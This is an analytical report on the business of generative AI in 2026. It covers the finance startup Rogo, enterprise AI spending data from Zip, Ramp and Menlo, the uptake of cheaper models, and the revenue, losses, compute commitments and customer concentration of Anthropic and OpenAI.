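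Rogo also grew, from more than 25,000 users at 150 institutions in February to more than 40,000 at over 300 in August, according to 华尔街见闻's *3个月估值翻2倍！这家AI金融独角兽，要抢华尔街分析师“饭碗”了* (2026). Rogo charges per user, so its revenue probably rose by about as much as its number of users, 60%, unless it changed its prices.

Rogo owns few of the parts it works with. Its models come from OpenAI and Anthropic and its financial data from suppliers such as Capital IQ and PitchBook, while its agent edits spreadsheets in Microsoft's Excel. Rogo's own contribution is mostly connecting these parts. It built controls that keep confidential deals apart and record every action for auditors, and it sends former bankers and engineers to customers' offices to adapt its agents. At the investment bank Baird, which has about 600 Rogo accounts, participation reached 95% within months.

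Gabe Stengel, Rogo's chief executive, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI will never want to do much of this work. In a podcast interview that Wallstreetcn summarizes, he gives the example of data rooms, the secure online folders where companies exchange documents during a takeover. Finance consists of many small markets, each with its own data and regulations. Stengel thinks a company that served them well could reach $5 billion in revenue, but he says that would be too little to interest Anthropic.

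Anthropic has already launched agents for financial services, so Stengel's argument applies better to data rooms and compliance systems than to the analysts' work that made Rogo popular. It also gives little support to the view that application startups will earn the most, because even $5 billion would be only 7% of what Anthropic and OpenAI were earning together in May. If Rogo survives because its market is too small for Anthropic and OpenAI to pursue, it could prosper for years without much effect on their 89% share.

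### Where business spending is going

Most of the spending data shows that AI suppliers are gaining on older software companies, but not which kind of AI supplier is gaining most. In September 2026, The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* reported figures from Zip, which makes software that companies use to manage their purchases. AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Sierra, received 8% of the money that Zip's customers spent.

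Purchase records are better evidence than surveys of what managers plan to buy. However, Zip's customers are not a random sample of businesses, and the 8% figure combines model developers and application startups. The figure may also exclude some purchases of Claude, because nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud companies and could appear in a buyer's records as payments to Amazon or Google.

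Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) is more encouraging for application startups. It draws on more than $100 billion of transactions by companies in several industries. In categories such as sales software and product analytics, young companies that built their products around AI gained an average of more than five percentage points of adoption in a year, while established suppliers lost ground. Adoption measures how many businesses buy a product, so a small subscription counts as much as a large contract, and the young companies still have to pay for models.

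Coding most clearly supports the view that model developers will earn the most. Businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding in 2026, and two companies took 70% of it (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). One company's coding assistant, probably Claude Code given Anthropic's lead in coding, had more than half of the market. All other sellers shared the remaining $10 billion or so.

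Model developers also launched their own applications earliest in coding, so coding may show what will happen in law and finance. But programmers are unusually willing to try new tools, and software can test an agent's code automatically. Model developers may find it harder to repeat their success in work that a computer cannot check so easily, such as contracts, which a lawyer has to read.

SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports Menlo's latest estimate that businesses will spend $176.8 billion on deploying AI in 2026, with only 22% coming from software budgets. The other $138 billion is additional money for AI suppliers, so these companies aren't competing only for existing software budgets. Application startups can therefore grow quickly even while their share falls, as they did in the six months before the May count.

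Menlo has invested in Anthropic and gains if people believe this market is large. It now puts the 2025 total at $33 billion, down from the $37 billion it originally published, so it seems to have changed what it counts. The reported growth is probably real, but the fivefold figure is less reliable.

### Whether customers switch to cheaper models

The case for application makers depends heavily on models becoming interchangeable. Customers have reasons to look for cheaper models. Foundation Capital's *AI’s winner-take-all era is over* (2026) says that finance chiefs see high token bills with little measurable benefit, and that Uber reportedly used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Foundation Capital is a venture capital firm, so it has an interest in a market with room for many companies.

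YipitData, which analyzes spending for investors, found no shift to cheaper models among almost 3,000 small and medium-sized businesses that together spent about $3 billion on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Such companies watch their costs and can change suppliers quickly, so YipitData expected any move to downloadable models to appear among them first. Google's Gemini and Anthropic dominated the businesses' spending on models, while Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and similar models received almost nothing.

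Yet Semafor reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens on OpenRouter doubled in six months. Both findings can be true because downloadable models cost much less. If they handled 30% of all tokens at a tenth of the leaders' price, they would account for only about 4% of spending. The panel could also miss a company that downloads a model and runs it on rented servers, since its bill might list only the servers.

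So far the spending data favors the model developers. The token data is an early warning for them, because they lose potential revenue each time a job moves to a cheap model. Application startups would not necessarily keep the savings. If every legal startup can buy the same cheap model, competition may force them to pass most of the savings on to law firms.

### Companies that supply both sides

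Neither view includes much about the businesses that sell to both model developers and application makers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker’s 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) describes how LSEG, PitchBook and Daloopa sell financial data to both the leading AI developers and specialized startups. These data companies can earn money whichever product the banks choose. Data centre operators are in a similar position on a far larger scale, since they receive most of what customers spend on generative AI.

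Some of the leaders' share may come from how much money they have raised, though both views explain it by what they sell. The companies on Forbes' 2026 list of 50 leading private AI companies have raised $305.6 billion in total, and OpenAI and Anthropic raised $242.6 billion of it, or 79%, according to MarketScale's *AI startups collectively raised $305.6 billion*. That money pays for training models, hiring salespeople and supporting products that do not yet make a profit.

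## Spending, profit and dependence on large customers

Anthropic and OpenAI raise so much money partly because they spend so much. Together they reportedly burn more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training new models. Judging by Anthropic's accounts, OpenAI burned almost all of that, at least up to June 2026.

### Burn, operating loss and net loss

Cash burn is how much more cash a company pays out than it takes in, not counting money from investors and lenders. An operating loss is how much the costs of running the business exceed revenue, including costs that involve no cash payment, such as shares given to employees. A net loss also includes interest, taxes and changes in the value of what the company owns and owes.

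Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion, but the company had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion over the same period.

About 90% of the net loss, $72.4 billion, was a non-cash charge on convertible notes and similar agreements (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). A convertible note is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can exchange the loan for shares worth $100. If the shares triple in value, the investor's claim is worth $300, and the company records a $200 loss because it now owes more, although it has paid out no cash. Anthropic's charge was large because the company's value had risen so much. Such charges stop once the notes become shares, which Mowshowitz thinks had in effect already happened.

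In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion, an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors attributed the gap between the two losses to the same kind of revaluation.

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Rijo. It had therefore used less than $10 billion of investors' money. By contrast, OpenAI's recent losses alone could account for the reported $30 billion.

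The claim that most of the money goes on training fits Anthropic's costs. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on answering customers' requests and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. The larger figure probably includes the smaller one, because adding them together would put first-quarter computing costs above Anthropic's total operating costs for that quarter. Even then, model development cost about $7.3 billion, three times as much as serving customers.

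### Anthropic's profit in the second quarter

Anthropic made an operating profit in only one of the three quarters it has reported for 2026. The costs below are revenue minus the operating result, and the first-quarter loss is the half-year total minus the second quarter's profit.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | −$1.67 billion |
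| April to June | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | +$974 million |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | −$567 million |

Computing alone probably took close to 90% of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter. That share fell to 48% in the second because sales more than doubled while computing costs rose by only about a third. As a result, Anthropic made a profit, even though it paid much larger fees to its cloud partners and gave its staff more shares.

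According to Rijo, Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a donation matching program.

The donation charge alone can explain the whole swing. Without it, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue. That is almost exactly the same margin as in the second quarter, assuming that quarter had no similar charge, even though revenue was 47% higher.

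The short-term computing matters more for the future because Anthropic has to pay for it in cash. If long contracts were 30% cheaper, for example, they would have saved Anthropic $1.5 billion in the quarter. One of its more flexible contracts, with SpaceX, costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to InterCapital, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

### OpenAI's larger losses

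OpenAI told investors that its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second. The adjusted figure leaves out certain costs, including $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's $567 million loss includes such pay, so comparing the two headline figures understates OpenAI's loss relative to Anthropic's.

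Anthropic also publishes an adjusted measure, and Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report that it came to 11% of third-quarter revenue. Readers can therefore compare the companies with or without adjustments.

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating result | about +$1.9 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Operating result including pay in shares | −$0.6 billion | about −$13.5 billion |

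Each company decides what to leave out of its adjusted figure, so the first row is only a rough comparison. OpenAI's figure in the second row would be worse if it had also left out other costs. But the gap is close to $13 billion in both rows, which is far too large for differences in definition to explain.

In 2025 the two companies' operating losses were much closer relative to revenue. OpenAI lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue, and Anthropic lost more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, or at least $1.74 per dollar. By the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI was losing about $1.35 per dollar, including stock compensation, and Anthropic was losing three cents.

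OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third, but the second quarter was unusually bad. The first-quarter margin was about −122%, according to a report in The Information cited by the newsletter Augment Pulse, which would be a loss of $7 billion. From the second quarter to the third, OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its adjusted costs by $4.1 billion, or $1.24 in added costs for each added dollar of revenue.

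Cape Fear Advisors calculates that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs for 2025 went to one supplier, Microsoft.

### Computing that Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's reported spending commitments grew with each version of its prospectus, partly because the totals covered different things. According to 量子位's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), the confidential draft that Reuters saw listed at least $518 billion over ten years, and Anthropic could not cancel 80% of it. Anthropic would therefore owe about $414 billion even if it did not need the computing. The S-1 of 26 October listed at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, and chip leases brought the total to as much as $750 billion. A week later, the first amendment to the S-1 put all purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, including contracts signed after September.

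Rijo describes the $895.4 billion as spread over two decades. Equal payments would be about $45 billion a year, which Anthropic could afford at its third-quarter sales rate of $67.8 billion a year. If most of the payments fell in the first ten years, the annual cost would be closer to $90 billion. Anthropic would then need sales of about $187 billion a year to keep computing at 48% of revenue.

Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. As of June, the company had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations (revenue under signed contracts for services it has yet to deliver), which is less than one quarter's sales. Herrera and Kahn report that many customers can leave with little or no notice, so Anthropic now offers lower token prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. If enough of them accept, the gap between Anthropic's commitments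 and its customers' would narrow.

Fixed costs make profit very sensitive to sales. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been 10% (about $1.7 billion) lower, its fees to cloud partners would have fallen by roughly $0.3 billion. With other costs unchanged, its operating loss would have been about $2 billion instead of $567 million. Sales above expectations would improve the result just as quickly, as long as Anthropic had spare computing capacity to meet the demand.

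Signing fewer contracts in advance would also have a cost, given the price of short-term computing in the third quarter. Anthropic also has time to adjust if demand weakens. It held more than $130 billion in June and, according to Parekh, was seeking up to $64 billion more from its share offering in November. But its cash and the full proceeds of the offering would cover less than a quarter of the commitments.

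### A few large customers

Two customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million. The prospectus does not name them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* identifies them as Cursor and Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, but 量子位 treats this as investor speculation.

Cursor is just barely a plausible candidate. Its reported growth during 2025 implies sales of roughly $550 million for the year, so it would have had to pay Anthropic about as much as it took in. A startup can operate with a negative gross margin for a while. If the identification is right, both customers now belong to companies with reasons to use other models, since SpaceX has its own and Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI.

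Anthropic's revenue is now so much larger that two customers are unlikely to provide a quarter of it. In the year to September 2026, about 250 customers each paid the company more than $10 million. Spending within those companies is still very uneven. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports figures from the S-1 for Claude's plan for large organizations. Users who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of Claude Code users cost $1,500, about 20 times as much.

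Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment for businesses, found a similar concentration across OpenAI and Anthropic. Its lead economist, Kharazian (2026), writes in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue the two companies get from businesses on Ramp. Most of that 1% are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies, so a fall in startup funding could make many of them cut back at once.

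If the top 1% of businesses cut their spending by 10%, total spending would fall by 8%. All the other businesses together would have to spend 40% more to make up for it. In September, the median business that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee, compared with $9,568 at the median business in the top 1%.

### What Ramp can and cannot measure

Ramp bases its AI index on payments by more than 85,000 American businesses. Its software finds AI purchases by reading the individual lines on receipts and bills. Most of the payment volume comes from invoices rather than cards. The index leaves out free tools and subscriptions that employees pay for themselves.

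Ramp's sample is not typical of American business, and Ramp says its customers are more tech-forward than most. Early in 2026 it estimated that 50.4% of businesses paid for AI, while the government's survey found that only 18.9% used it. An earlier Fortune profile put Ramp's share of the American business card market at about 1.5%. SaaStr's claim that a few hundred companies produce most of the two developers' revenue is therefore overstated. Ramp's 80% figure excludes consumers and foreign customers, and it may not hold for the large corporations that use other payment systems.

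The figures for the top 1% also change considerably after publication, because the group is small and some transactions arrive late. Ramp first put July's spending at about $7,400 per employee, then at $7,976, and later at $9,873. It raised August's figure from $7,205 to $8,568. These revisions are larger than the fall from July to August that attracted attention, although the revised figures still show a fall.

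### Falling token prices

The average price that Ramp's customers paid for a million tokens peaked at $1.15 in March 2026. By September it had fallen 41% to $0.68, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Part of the decline came from price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic. The average also falls when customers choose cheaper models, and some businesses had made standard models the default for their staff.

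Between late September and late October, the average price per token fell about 21%, but token volume rose 37%, so token spending rose 8.9%. These numbers come from a smaller group of businesses that use Ramp's tool for managing token costs, and Ramp warns that the group does not represent all AI spending on its platform.

Among the top 1% of spenders, spending per employee fell 13% in August and recovered in September, but was still 3% below July. Their usage had not grown fast enough to keep spending up. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, cites competition from cheaper and more efficient models. According to SaaStr, a task cost about 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5.

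SaaStr links this to the slowdown in Anthropic's sales and argues that price cuts mattered more than summer holidays. Anthropic would have needed about $1.4 billion more third-quarter revenue to match the previous quarter's increase. Its price cuts account for an estimated $600 million of that, or a little over 40%. A holiday dip as large as December's, which SaaStr puts at 3% of a quarter's sales, would explain another $500 million. Together they would account for about three-quarters of the shortfall, so weakening demand would explain less of it than the flat spending data suggested.

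### The October recovery

In October, AI spending on Ramp rose 1.65% to a new peak, and spending per employee in the top 1% rose 9% to about $10,200. But Kharazian still considered growth outside that group sluggish.

Ramp's data on individual suppliers conflict. Kharazian reports that token spending in October grew 0.5% for Anthropic and 2.1% for OpenAI. The weekly figures from Ramp's cost management tool imply that between late September and late October, spending rose 28% for Anthropic and fell about 14% for OpenAI. Anthropic's own annualized revenue grew 14% in October, about midway between Ramp's two figures for the company. Ramp's data are therefore more useful for showing how unevenly businesses spend than for predicting either developer's monthly revenue.

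Engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The share from customer service and support had risen from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, possibly because companies were using models to run chatbots. This makes the model developers less dependent on programmers as customers, but Kharazian expects much of the customer service work to go to fast, cheap models rather than the most profitable ones.
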